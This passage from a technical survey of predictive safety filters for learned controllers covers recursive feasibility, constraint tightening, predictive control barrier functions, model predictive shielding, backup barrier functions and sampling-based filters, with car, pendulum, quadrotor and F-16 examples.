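These inputs take the machine from $x_1^*$ through $x_2^*,\dots,x_N^*$ to $f(x_N^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*))$. The states before $x_N^*$ satisfied the constraints in the old plan. The state $x_N^*$ lies in $S_f$ and therefore in $X$, and the new final state lies in $S_f$ by assumption. The shifted sequence is therefore a valid plan at step $k+1$. By induction, a valid plan exists at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. Since every input the filter applies is the first input of a valid plan, the machine never violates a constraint.

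The shifted plan guarantees that at least one valid plan exists, but the filter doesn't have to use it. The filter usually finds another plan whose first input is closer to the new proposal.

The states from which a plan exists form a control invariant set. The method doesn't need to compute or store this set, so it can handle more state variables than a grid-based method can. A longer horizon never shrinks the set and may enlarge it, because the terminal controller can extend any $N$-step plan to $N+1$ steps by adding one more input.

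### The stored plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger require less than an invariant terminal set. Once the machine enters $S_f$, their terminal controller must keep it within its constraints forever, but the machine may leave $S_f$ again. In their pendulum example, the terminal set contains the states within 30° of hanging straight down and slower than 30° per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum released at 30° swings through the bottom faster than 30° per second, so it leaves the set, but it stays far from the position limits at −90° and 190°.

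This weaker condition makes the terminal set easier to find, but the appended input may now lead out of $S_f$, and a plan of full length may no longer exist. The filter then shortens the horizon. If the last successful plan had $N$ steps, then after $j$ failures in a row its remaining $N-j$ inputs still lead to the terminal set, so a plan of $N-j$ steps exists. When no steps remain, the machine is in $S_f$ and the terminal controller takes over. The filter returns to normal operation as soon as a plan of full length exists again.

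If the model is exact, the filter can replay the last stored plan instead of solving the shortened problem, as the filter of Park and colleagues does. This also works when the solver crashes or runs late. The car's stored plan always ends in a stop, so a failed computation at worst causes unnecessary braking. The first computation must still succeed before the machine starts, because there is no earlier plan to replay.

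### Margins for model error

If the model is slightly wrong, the machine arrives near $x_1^*$ instead of exactly there, and the rest of the old plan may no longer be valid. Constraint tightening deals with this by requiring planned states to stay inside the constraints by a margin that grows along the plan.

Suppose wheel slip can bring the moving car up to 1 cm closer to the wall than the model predicts in each step. The filter then requires the planned distance after $i$ steps to be at least $i$ cm, so a 20-step plan must end at least 20 cm from the wall. After one step, the car may be 1 cm closer than planned, which reduces the old plan's margin in step $i+1$ from $i+1$ cm to $i$ cm. That step is now step $i$ of the new plan, which requires only $i$ cm. The rest of the old plan therefore remains valid, but it has only 19 steps and may end only 19 cm from the wall. A full 20-step plan may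 not exist, so the proof uses the shortened horizon. From 10 m/s, the car now needs 10.2 m to stop instead of 10 m.

In this example an error, once made, remains for the rest of the plan. Many machines can steer back towards a plan, and then the margins can grow more slowly. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that some tracking controller could shrink any small deviation from a planned trajectory by a factor of about $\sqrt\rho$ per step, with $\rho < 1$. They write the state constraints as $A_x x \le \mathbf{1}$ and tighten them to

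$$A_x x_i \le (1-\epsilon_i)\mathbf{1}, \qquad \epsilon_0 = 0, \quad \epsilon_{i+1} = \epsilon_i + \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}\,\epsilon .$$

The difference $\epsilon_{i+1}-\epsilon_i$ allows for the deviation that remains after $i$ steps of correction. If corrections halve the deviation at every step, the margin never exceeds $2\epsilon$. If they barely reduce it, the margin grows almost in proportion to $i$, as it does for the car. The input limits and the terminal set shrink in the same way.

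The margin restricts how long a plan can be. When corrections are slow, $\epsilon$ has to stay below about $1/N$, since otherwise the tightened constraints can't be satisfied at the end of the plan. In their quadrotor experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger used $\rho = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 20$, which tightens the limits at the end of the plan by 20%. The tightening adds almost no computation, because it changes the numbers in the constraints without adding variables.

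A model learned from data is accurate only where there are data, so a single error bound for the whole state space would have to be large enough to cover the worst region. The filter therefore also requires each planned state and input to lie where the model's estimated error is below a threshold. Like the other constraints, this threshold becomes stricter along the plan.

The resulting theorem guarantees that if a plan exists at the start, the machine satisfies all constraints for the whole run with at least a chosen probability $p$. It holds if the terminal and tracking controllers exist, if the error estimate covers the true error with probability $p$ throughout the run, and if the estimate changes slowly enough between neighbouring states. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the exact constants may be difficult to compute. In practice they choose $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ by experiment,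 using systems sampled from the learned distribution.

Model error also makes the stored plan harder to use. The proof uses the tracking controller to correct the old plan and so show that a shortened one exists, but the filter never runs that controller. If the solver fails, replaying the stored inputs without correction lets the deviation from the plan grow. A designer who wants a fallback that works without a solver must also build the tracking controller.

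Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, extended the tightening to machines that cannot measure their full state. Their filter combines an observer, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, with a bound on the estimation error. In its simplest form the bound follows

$$\bar e_{k+1} = \rho_o\, \bar e_k + \sigma,$$

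where $\rho_o < 1$ is the rate at which the observer corrects old errors and $\sigma$ covers new disturbances. The bound settles at $\sigma/(1-\rho_o)$, and the filter adds a corresponding margin to its constraints. Because the filter tracks the bound as a single number instead of propagating a set of possible states, the planning problem costs little more than one without errors. The offline work is larger, since the designer has to find functions that prove both the observer's convergence and the machine's ability to return to a plan. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a simulated mass, spring and damper.

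### The original experiments

Wabersich and Zeilinger first tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up without passing 190°. The motor was weak, and the filter started with only 10 data points, all near the hanging position. It planned 50 steps of 0.02 s with a target probability of 0.95. Without the filter, the learning controller found a swing-up after some episodes but far exceeded the position limits. With the filter, the motion was cautious during 120 episodes. After the 18,000 data points from these episodes were added to the model, a second round of learning achieved the full swing-up.

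An earlier version of the work, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), used a shorter horizon of 20 steps and slightly different limits. The pendulum swung up after 8 episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without a violation. The filter intervened less often as its model improved.

In the second, harder experiment, a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had to fly quickly from a height of 3.5 m to a landing position at 0.2 m without going below 0.175 m or exceeding a vertical speed of 1 m/s. The filter used a simpler model with 10 states and 3 inputs, fitted to test flights at a safe height. Every 20-step backup plan had to end at a height of at least 1.5 m, from which a simple controller could keep the quadrotor safe. The quadrotor often touched the ground during 240 learning episodes without the filter, but violated no constraints in 240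 episodes with it. By the end of learning with the filter, the learned controller flew the whole route without the filter intervening.

The quadrotor has twelve states, far too many for any practical grid, so the result is good evidence that the method scales. It is weaker evidence for a high level of safety. The target probability was only 0.9, and even 240 independent trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. The episodes were not independent, because each one influenced the next controller. Both experiments were simulations, and their margins came from sampling rather than from the theorem. IPOPT, a general-purpose nonlinear solver, solved the pendulum problem in real time.

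### How the horizon limits the car's speed

The filter can certify a state only if the machine can reach the terminal set within $N$ steps. The car needs 20 steps to stop from 10 m/s, so if every plan must end at standstill, the filter needs a horizon of at least 20 steps to certify that speed. With a 10-step horizon, it can certify only speeds up to 5 m/s.

This limit applies even when the wall is a kilometre away. At exactly 10 m/s, the only valid 20-step plan brakes fully at every step, so the filter brakes at once. The highest speed the car can hold is 9.5 m/s, because it can then coast for one step and still stop in the remaining 19. With a 10-step plan, it can hold only 4.5 m/s. Halving the horizon to save computation therefore keeps the safety proof valid but roughly halves the car's top speed.

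Doubling the horizon doubles the number of planned inputs and states. A solver that exploits the step-by-step structure of the plan then takes about twice as long per iteration, while one that ignores this structure can take up to eight times as long. Longer plans also require the model to be accurate further ahead and, as shown above, need larger margins at the end. Beyond some point, a longer horizon can make the filter more restrictive.

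A larger terminal set allows shorter plans. If the designer has already proved that full braking is safe whenever $v \le 5$ m/s and $d \ge v^2/10$, those states can form the terminal set. A car at 10 m/s and 10 m from the wall reaches 5 m/s and 2.5 m after ten steps of full braking, so a 10-step filter can now certify a state that previously required 20 steps. The offline proof covers the other ten. If the designer knows the largest safe set and uses it as the terminal set, a single step is enough.

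In *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) attribute conservative interventions mainly to model uncertainty and short horizons. For linear systems, they use robust backup plans the filter has already computed to enlarge the terminal set during operation. A new plan can then end where an old one is known to continue safely. They also improve the model as data arrive. Their simulated examples have up to 16 state variables.

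### Local and late solutions

The car's planning problem can be written as a QP because the car's dynamics are linear and the limits on its distance, speed and acceleration are linear inequalities. The objective can be quadratic because minimizing the squared difference between $u_0$ and $u_p$ gives the same input as minimizing the difference itself. A solver finds the global optimum of such a problem, and if it finds no feasible plan, then none exists, up to numerical tolerance. The 2018 linear filter benefits from this structure because established MPC solvers handle its problem in real time.

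A nonlinear model usually makes the problem non-convex, as the discrete-time barrier condition does for a robot passing an obstacle. Solvers such as IPOPT may then return only a local optimum.

The filter stays safe even if the solver stops at a local optimum, because the feasibility proof requires only that the last plan satisfied the constraints, not that it was the best one. A local optimum can, however, make the filter more restrictive than it needs to be. For example, if the controller steers right around an obstacle but the solver finds only a plan that passes on the left, the robot takes an unnecessary detour.

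A solver can also fail to find a valid plan when one exists. The filter then uses the stored plan, and the shifted version of that plan gives the solver a valid starting point at the next step. It is more dangerous if the solver returns a plan that violates a constraint, perhaps because it stopped early. The filter can detect this by simulating the planned inputs through the model and checking the result, which takes 20 model evaluations for the car. If the check fails, the filter uses the stored plan.

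The same fallback also works when the solver finishes late. A nonlinear solver may need ten iterations at one step and two hundred at the next. If the filter switches to the stored input at a fixed deadline, the guarantee no longer depends on the solver's run time, only on the time needed to check a plan, read the next stored input and apply any tracking correction. This again makes the filter less permissive. If the solver misses its deadline at 20 steps in a row, the car stops even if the road is clear.

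### Returning to the safe set after a disturbance

The stored plan no longer guarantees safety when a disturbance is larger than the designer expected. If a gust pushes a car 10 cm over the edge of its lane, for example, the planning problem has no solution, because every plan has to start from the current state, which already violates the constraint. The stored plan doesn't apply either, because it started from a different position.

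A common remedy is to soften the constraints. The filter replaces the state constraints $c(x) \le 0$ with $c(x_i) \le \xi_i$, where the slack $\xi_i \ge 0$ measures how far the planned state exceeds its limit. The input limits stay hard because the motor or brakes cannot exceed them. One optimization finds the smallest total slack, and a second finds the input closest to the proposed one while keeping the total slack at that minimum. A solution always exists, but the machine may never return to the safe set.

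The argument that proved feasibility does not prove that the slack shrinks to zero. Suppose the current plan's only violation is exceeding a limit by 0.1 in its fifth step. At the next control step, the shifted plan exceeds the same limit by 0.1 in its fourth step, so the total slack is unchanged.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, restore the proof by changing the first optimization to

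$$\begin{aligned}
h_{PB}(x) = \min_{u_i,\,\xi_i} \;& \alpha_f\, \xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \|\xi_i\| \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & x_0 = x, \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad u_i \in U, \\
& c(x_i) \le -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \quad h_f(x_N) \le \xi_N, \quad \xi_i \ge 0,
\end{aligned}$$

with margins $0 = \Delta_0 < \Delta_1 < \dots < \Delta_{N-1}$. The optimal value $h_{PB}$ is the predictive control barrier function (PCBF). It is zero where a plan exists without slack and positive elsewhere, so here small values are safe, the reverse of the sign convention used earlier.

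The growing margins make the shifted plan strictly better, because each state moves one step earlier, where the limit is looser. In one of the paper's examples, the margin increases by 0.005 per step, so a state that needs a slack of 0.1 at the fifth step needs only 0.095 at the fourth. These margins serve a different purpose from the earlier ones, which made room for model error.

The end of the plan needs separate treatment because the machine may be too far from the terminal set to reach it within $N$ steps. The function $h_f$ is a control barrier function that is at most zero in the terminal set. In a region around that set, some input can decrease $h_f$. Appending such an input to the shifted plan reduces the last slack. The weight $\alpha_f$ must be large enough for this reduction to outweigh any new slack in the step before.

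Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that $h_{PB}$ is itself a control barrier function and that, from any state where $h_{PB}$ is below a known threshold, the filter drives the system back to the set where $h_{PB} = 0$. The proof assumes an exact model and no further disturbances. It guarantees convergence but gives no bound on how long it takes, and the system may violate constraints on the way back.

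The simulations used an unstable linear system with two states and a car model with four. The car had to stay within 2 m of a centre line at about 5 m/s, and the filter planned 50 steps of 0.05 s. All the trajectories shown started at the edge of the proven recovery region and returned to the safe set. Designing $h_f$ for a nonlinear system requires solving two further optimization problems offline to global optimality. The paper suggests solving them from many random starting points, which finds the global optimum with high probability but does not prove that the solution found is the global one.

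The second optimization is the ordinary filter problem, with the tightened constraints relaxed by the slacks just found. The filter therefore solves two planning problems at each control step instead of one. The first depends only on the current state, so it can run in parallel with the learning controller, and its plan is a valid starting point for the second. Running the first in parallel saves time if the controller is slow, but a neural network usually runs much faster than a planning solver, so the saving is usually small.

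Inside the safe set all the slacks are zero, so a filter could try the tightened problem first and compute slacks only if it finds no plan. That would reduce the average computation time but not the worst case, which occurs after a disturbance, when a prompt answer matters most. Local optima are also a bigger problem than before, because the recovery proof compares the optimal slack at one step with that at the next, and it no longer holds if the solver returns a larger total slack than the shifted plan. Because $h_{PB}$ is continuous, a neural network can approximate it, and later filters use such a network to avoid solving either planning problem.

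### Chattering and the multi-step filter

A filter that changes the current command as little as possible may have to make large changes later. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) addresses chattering, in which the input oscillates between the controller's proposal and the filter's correction, as it did when the switching filter controlled the car. Each correction moves the machine to a state where the proposal is safe again, so the cycle repeats.

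Chattering can weaken the safety guarantee. Engineers usually identify a model and its error bounds from fairly smooth inputs, and these bounds may not hold when the input changes rapidly. A motor that follows slow commands accurately may lag or vibrate when the command reverses at every step. The safety proof then relies on an error bound that the filter's behaviour has invalidated. Large corrections can also degrade performance and safety.

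The standard objective leads to such corrections because it depends only on the first input. In the earlier example, the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the controller always requests full acceleration. With a long enough horizon, the filter still allows an acceleration of almost 4.8 m/s². One step later, the car has no distance to spare, and the filter has to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops.

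The multi-step filter instead compares the plan with the controller's expected proposals over several steps. With squared differences, its objective has the form

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} w_i\,\|u_i - u_{p,i}\|^2,$$

where $u_{p,i}$ is the expected proposal $i$ steps ahead and $w_i$ is a weight. In the example, the car could also brake evenly at 4.17 m/s² from the start and stop just before the wall after 24 steps. With equal weights over those 24 steps, accelerating first and then braking fully costs about 2,145, while even braking costs about 2,017. The multi-step filter therefore prefers to start braking early.

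Changing the objective doesn't affect the feasibility proof, which uses only the constraints. But the filter is no longer minimally invasive at the current step. It may reject an acceleration that is still safe because it predicts that the controller will keep proposing more. The filter also needs a prediction of future proposals. Putting the controller's neural network inside the optimization would make the problem non-convex even for a machine with linear dynamics. Predicting the proposals before the optimization starts, for example by holding the current one constant, takes less computation. A poor prediction makes the filter intervene at the wrong time, but it cannot make a valid plan unsafe.

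### When a learned controller with a filter is cheaper than MPC

A predictive filter solves almost the same kind of problem as a full model predictive controller. If both use the same model, horizon and constraints, replacing the controller with a neural network and a filter saves little computation, because the filter still has to solve the planning problem and the network adds its own running time. The replacement saves computation only if the filter's problem is easier to solve than the controller's.

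A safety filter can often plan over a shorter horizon than the main controller, because keeping a machine safe is simpler than controlling it well. A controller that plans a car's journey to a parking space 100 m away might need to look ten seconds or more ahead. The filter only has to show that the car can stop, which takes two seconds from 10 m/s. The filter may also be able to use a coarser model if the margins cover the additional error.

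In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with three joints and two flexible links. Flexible links bend and vibrate, so a good model divides each one into several segments. Going from two segments to five almost tripled the controller's average computation time but changed its speed and accuracy by less than 3%. They used three segments per link for the full controller, which gives a model with 18 state variables, and one per link for the filter, which gives 10. The filter also used a shorter horizon.

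A neural network learned to imitate the full controller from 100 demonstrations and another 500 that the controller supplied during training. The network and filter together needed about one eighth of the full controller's computation time. The arm ended somewhat further from its targets, and the filter greatly reduced collisions with a wall and the ground.

The results depended heavily on the learned controller. The imitating network proposed commands similar to those of a controller that respected the constraints, so the filter changed them only slightly. A reinforcement learning controller trained without a penalty for violations proposed more aggressive commands. With the filter, it lost much more performance and still violated some constraints.

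Those remaining violations show that the faster filter did not keep the guarantee of the original PSF. The simulated arm had ten segments per link, while the filter's model had one, and Mamedov and colleagues set the safety margins with a heuristic based on measurement noise. They also softened the state and obstacle constraints to help the solver. Their evidence for safety is therefore experimental, even though the filter has the same structure as the original PSF, which has a proof. To keep the proof, they would need a bound on the error of the one-segment model and margins large enough to cover it. Such margins could make the filter too restrictive, and using a more accurate model would lose part of the eightfold saving in computation.

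## Checking a backup plan instead of searching for the best one, 2018 to 2026

A predictive filter spends most of its computing time finding the plan whose first input is closest to the controller's proposal. The safety proof holds for any valid plan, so since 2018 several groups have kept the model and cut most of the search. Their filters simulate a fixed backup policy, test the learned controller's own plan or draw plans at random. The method that takes the least computing time has no backup plan, which is also its weakness.

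### Correcting only the next step

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a learning controller to respect its limits throughout training, on machines such as robots and data-centre cooling units. Their "safety layer" predicts only the quantities that have limits, and only one step ahead. If $c_i$ is such a quantity and $C_i$ its upper limit, the prediction is

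$$c_i(x^+) \approx c_i(x) + b_i(x)^\top u,$$

where a small neural network supplies $b_i$. They fitted the network beforehand to 1,000 episodes of random actions. Because the prediction is linear in $u$, finding the closest input that meets the limits is a QP. If at most one limit is active, the QP has a closed-form solution:

$$\lambda_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b_i^\top u_p + c_i - C_i}{\|b_i\|^2}\right), \qquad u = u_p - \lambda_{j}\, b_{j},$$

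where $j$ is the limit with the largest $\lambda$. This is the same projection as in the barrier filter with one constraint, and it takes a few multiplications. In a corner, where two walls matter at once, correcting for one wall can steer the machine into the other.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two in which the controller set a ball's velocity and two in which it set a spaceship's thrust. They recorded no violations in 10 runs of each task, whereas penalizing violations in the reward never eliminated them.

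These results are not a guarantee, as the car example shows. The car's distance to the wall after one step is $d - 0.1v - 0.005a$, but the linear prediction has no term for motion that continues when the input is zero. A network fitted to random accelerations that average zero would learn the coefficient 0.005 and predict that a coasting car stays where it is. The ball tasks avoid this problem because the input is the velocity itself. Adding the missing term would correct the prediction, but the layer would still check only one step ahead, and a one-step check let the car coast at 10 m/s towards a wall 2 m away.

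Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects, and they rely on a margin inside the limits to allow for them. In the spaceship corridor, which is 1 unit wide, the layer starts correcting 0.05 units from each wall. A margin helps only if the machine can stop within it. With a one-metre margin, the car could stop in time only from speeds up to about 3.2 m/s, even if it braked fully on entering the margin.

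The safety layer therefore uses no planning, no solver and little of the model. Its safety is not proven, even for the next step, because the learned prediction has no error bound. Apart from the slack, it restricts the controller's actions only a little.

### Simulating one backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter that looks further ahead but considers only one plan. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as full braking, and an invariant set in which that policy is safe forever. At every step, the filter predicts where the learner's command would take the machine and simulates the backup policy from there for up to $N$ steps. If the simulated run reaches the invariant set without a violation, the filter applies the learner's command. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's input.

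A state is recoverable if the backup policy safely reaches the invariant set from it within the horizon. The safety proof is the same induction as for the PSF, with the backup run as the plan. The filter accepts the learner's command only after checking that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the command, the machine follows the backup policy, and the next state is recoverable because the rest of the current backup run leads safely from it to the invariant set. Inside that set, the backup policy keeps the machine safe. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore never violates a constraint if the model is exact and there are no disturbances.

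The check takes at most $N$ evaluations of the model and the backup policy and needs no solver. This limit makes its worst-case execution time much easier to bound than that of a nonlinear optimization. Bastani also notes that a check that runs out of time can count as failed. The filter then applies the backup input, which is safe without a new check.

Shielding usually certifies fewer states than a PSF with the same horizon and terminal set. It never certifies more, because every successful backup run is a plan that the PSF could also have used. Suppose the car's backup policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², half of what the brakes can deliver. At 10 m/s the car then needs 20 m to stop instead of 10 m. Stopping also takes 4 seconds, so a simulation of 20 steps can certify only speeds up to 5 m/s, however far away the wall is.

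In Bastani's experiment, an extreme case, a simulated cart had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. One version of the shield had a backup policy that could balance the pole near a resting position but could not bring a moving cart back to rest. This shield kept the pole up, but the cart could hardly move because it had to stay in the small set of states around a resting position. Adding a recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning, let the cart travel much further, though not as far as without a shield.

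The recovery policy needs no separate proof because the filter simulates it before relying on it. A bad recovery policy makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe. When Bastani lengthened the runs from 200 to 1,000 steps, the unshielded controller spent almost no time in safe states, while both shielded versions stayed safe throughout. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment because Bastani computed the invariant set from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

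Later versions of shielding bring back some of the search. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) use a robust model predictive controller as the backup policy to handle random disturbances. They estimate its margins from sampled trajectories, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani (2024) argue that a fixed backup policy ignores the task and often hinders progress. They use a local planner to search for recovery actions that are both safe and useful for the task.

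### A barrier condition along the backup run

Shielding switches abruptly between the learner and the backup policy, as the HJ switching filter does, while backup CBFs use the same simulated run to correct the learner's actions gradually.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain the construction. Let $\varphi(x,s)$ be the state that the backup policy $\pi_b$ reaches $s$ seconds after starting from $x$. If $h_C \ge 0$ describes the constraints and $h_S \ge 0$ a small invariant set, the barrier function is

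$$h(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le s \le T} h_C(\varphi(x,s)),\; h_S(\varphi(x,T))\Big\}.$$

It measures how close the backup run comes to failing. For the car under full braking, the smallest distance during the run is $d - v^2/10$, so the simulation reproduces the stopping-distance formula without anyone having to derive it.

The filter also has to know how the present input would change the run. It computes the sensitivity matrix $\Phi(x,s) = \partial\varphi(x,s)/\partial x$, which describes how a small change in the present state shifts the state $s$ seconds later. For a control-affine model, the condition of Chen and colleagues at each point of the run simplifies to

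$$\nabla h_C(\varphi(x,s))^\top\, \Phi(x,s)\, g(x)\,\big(u - \pi_b(x)\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h_C(\varphi(x,s))\big).$$

The left side is the effect of departing from the backup input, so it is zero when $u = \pi_b(x)$. The backup input therefore always satisfies the condition inside the safe set. A similar condition covers the end of the run. As a result, the QP always has a solution within the input limits, which a hand-written barrier function often does not ensure. For the car, the condition at the moment of standstill with $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ is $-\tfrac{v}{5}(a+5) \ge -\gamma\,(d - v^2/10)$, the same inequality as before.

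Unlike a PSF, this filter searches only over the present input, but it still requires considerable computation. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) counts $n + n^2$ differential equations for $n$ state variables, or 12 for a three-state car and 272 for a 16-state quadrotor. The QP also has a constraint for each sampled point of the run. Chen and colleagues measured about 5 ms per step for the car and 33 ms for the quadrotor, most of it spent on the QP. HJ reachability needed 37 seconds of offline computation for the car and could not handle the quadrotor.

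The car had to stay in its lane, and with a mild backup policy the certified set was clearly smaller than the one from HJ reachability. With more aggressive steering and a backup policy that slowed the car to a stop, the two sets were almost identical. A good backup policy can therefore recover most of the lost permissiveness. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) describes another way to recover some of it, which is to enlarge the small invariant set offline and extend the backup controller to match.

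The guarantee assumes continuous time and an exact model. If the constraints are checked only at some points of the run, the designer also needs a bound on how much they can change between those points. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) and *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extend the method to uncertain dynamics.

A simpler filter avoids both the sensitivities and the QP by mixing the two commands:

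$$u = (1-\mu)\,u_p + \mu\,\pi_b(x), \qquad \mu = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h(x)\}}.$$

The weight on the backup policy, $\mu$, is close to zero far inside the safe set, so the controller has almost full control there. On the boundary $\mu = 1$, and the backup policy takes over and keeps the state in the set. The filter simulates only the backup run, which reduces the number of differential equations from $n+n^2$ to $n$.

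Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put this filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup policy. During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter completed all 14 test points, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft did not follow the filter's commands exactly. The eight-state model treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind, so the flights are good evidence that the filter is practical but do not show that the theorem's assumptions held.

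Mixing can make the command oscillate near the boundary. This happened in a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, where the controller pushed towards the limit and the backup policy pushed away from it. They instead compute the smallest $\mu$ that satisfies the barrier conditions. Each condition is linear in $\mu$ and holds at $\mu = 1$, so each one that fails at $\mu = 0$ gives a lower bound on $\mu$, and the largest of these bounds is the answer. This removes the QP and keeps the invariance proof, though the filter again needs some sensitivity information. The filter can choose only commands between the proposal and the backup input. With a single input, as in their simulation, this restriction need not make the correction larger than necessary. For a car that can both steer and brake, it may rule out a small steering correction that would have been enough.

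### Solving only when the learner's own plan fails

The learned controller can also supply the backup plan. In *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter*, Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues (2023) first simulate the learned controller for $N$ steps. If the simulated run satisfies tightened constraints and ends in a tightened terminal set, the filter applies the proposed command. Otherwise, it solves the full planning problem.

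The trigger does not make the filter more restrictive. A successful run is a valid plan whose first input is the proposal, so the solver would also have returned the proposal. The usual feasibility argument still carries over to the next step, because the applied input is the first step of a valid plan.

The margins cover any disturbance of size up to $L_d$. If the model can magnify the difference between two states by at most a factor $L_f$ per step, a planned state $i$ steps ahead must satisfy

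$$b(x_i) \ge L_b L_d \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} L_f^{\,j},$$

where $b \ge 0$ describes the constraint and $L_b$ bounds how fast $b$ changes with the state. Shaw Cortez and colleagues prove that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step and the machine never violates a constraint. The proof needs a valid terminal barrier function. In their two-tank example they checked that function on a grid of 10,000 states, and in a building example they assumed it was valid.

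Larger disturbances make the filter more restrictive. The liquid in each tank had to stay between 0.2 and 1, and $L_f$ was 1.205. When the disturbance bound $L_d$ rose from 0.0000542 to 0.00145, the horizon was shortened from 20 steps to 6. With 20 steps, the margin at the end of the plan would have grown to about 0.29 on each side of a range 0.8 wide. With 6 steps, the margin was about 0.015, but the shorter plans kept the liquid closer to the terminal set.

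On the two tanks, the new filter was 66% faster than Wabersich and Zeilinger's PCBF filter. Only part of the speedup comes from the trigger, because the PCBF filter solves two optimization problems at every step and the new filter solves at most one.

The trigger lowers only the average computation time. Suppose the simulation takes 1 ms, the solver takes 20 ms, and one step in ten triggers the solver. The average is then 3 ms, but the worst case is 21 ms, 1 ms longer than without the trigger. Even the average may not improve. In the building example, the controller saved energy by keeping the temperature close to its limit, so the filter had to solve the planning problem at every step.

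A fixed deadline with a stored plan, as in the PSF, would limit the worst case. Replaying that plan here would need no tracking controller, because the margins already allow for uncorrected deviations. Shaw Cortez and colleagues prove that such a replay is safe for up to $N$ steps but do not use it as a fallback.

### Drawing backup plans at random

Park and colleagues' filter tests many plans instead of one, without running an optimizer until it converges. It predicts the state after the proposed command and creates 12 candidate input sequences starting from that state. Over five rounds, Stein variational gradient descent moves the candidates towards safer trajectories and pushes them apart, so that some can pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. The filter then centres a Gaussian on each candidate, gives the safer ones more weight and draws 757 new sequences from the mixture.

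If at least one of these sequences is safe, the filter applies the proposal and stores the safest sequence. Otherwise it falls back on its stored plan, and the usual induction shows that the machine stays safe. The proof also requires the filter to accept the controller's first command, because it has no stored plan before then. Drawing fewer samples would only make the filter miss more safe plans and intervene more often.

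The method does not need a solver to converge, and it works with constraints that are not smooth. It may not reduce computation, however. With a 20-step horizon, 757 sequences require 15,140 model evaluations, compared with about 20 for one backup policy, though a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel. Park and colleagues report no computing times.

Their probabilistic guarantee concerns restrictiveness. If the filter draws

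$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

sequences and finds none that is safe, then with confidence $1-\beta$ a new draw from the same distribution would be safe with probability at most $\epsilon$. The 757 samples correspond to $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$. The bound does not mean that a safe plan is unlikely to exist, since the distribution may rarely produce plans for the one route that is open.

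Park and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler one that samples from a single Gaussian distribution, placing a simulated robot at each point of a fine grid among obstacles. Their filter intervened at 4,672 positions and the simpler one at 5,730. At those positions, at most 0.39% of new draws were safe for their filter and at most 0.36% for the simpler one. The simpler filter intervened more often and, in another test, left the robot stuck in front of the obstacles, even though it looks slightly better by the theorem's measure. Using ten times as many samples reduced the interventions of Park and colleagues' filter by less than 3%, so the choice of distribution mattered more than the number of draws.

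At a simulated intersection with a learned controller, the filter reduced collisions from 15 to zero in 100 cases with five vehicles. It intervened in 38 cases, 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway.

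## Learned certificates in place of the planning horizon, 2022 to 2026

A filter that tests backup plans has to predict many steps ahead every time it runs. A learned certificate moves this work offline. The designer solves the planning problem for many sampled states and fits a neural network to the results, so the online filter only has to predict one step ahead. Instead of a backup plan, the filter then uses the network's slightly inaccurate estimate of how safe a state is.

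Two groups have analysed how such errors affect the safety proof. At ETH Zurich, Didier and Zeilinger approximate the PCBF, and their filter always returns an answer and drives the machine to a neighbourhood of the safe set. At Delft University of Technology, He et al. learn a single function of both the state and the input, which makes the online problem easier to solve. Their filter keeps the machine strictly within its constraints, but only if the network's error is small enough. In both designs, a function value of zero or below means safe.

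### Learning the PCBF

The exact PCBF, $h_{PB}(x)$, is the smallest total constraint relaxation that a backup plan needs from the state $x$. The original filter solves two planning problems per step to use it. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) replaced $h_{PB}$ with a neural network $\hat h$. Didier and Zeilinger have since extended the method.

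The PCBF is a better training target for a network than the filter itself because it is continuous and depends only on the state. The filter's output can jump, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and a network trained to imitate it may learn the unsafe average. The output also depends on the proposed command, so the training data would have to cover more variables.

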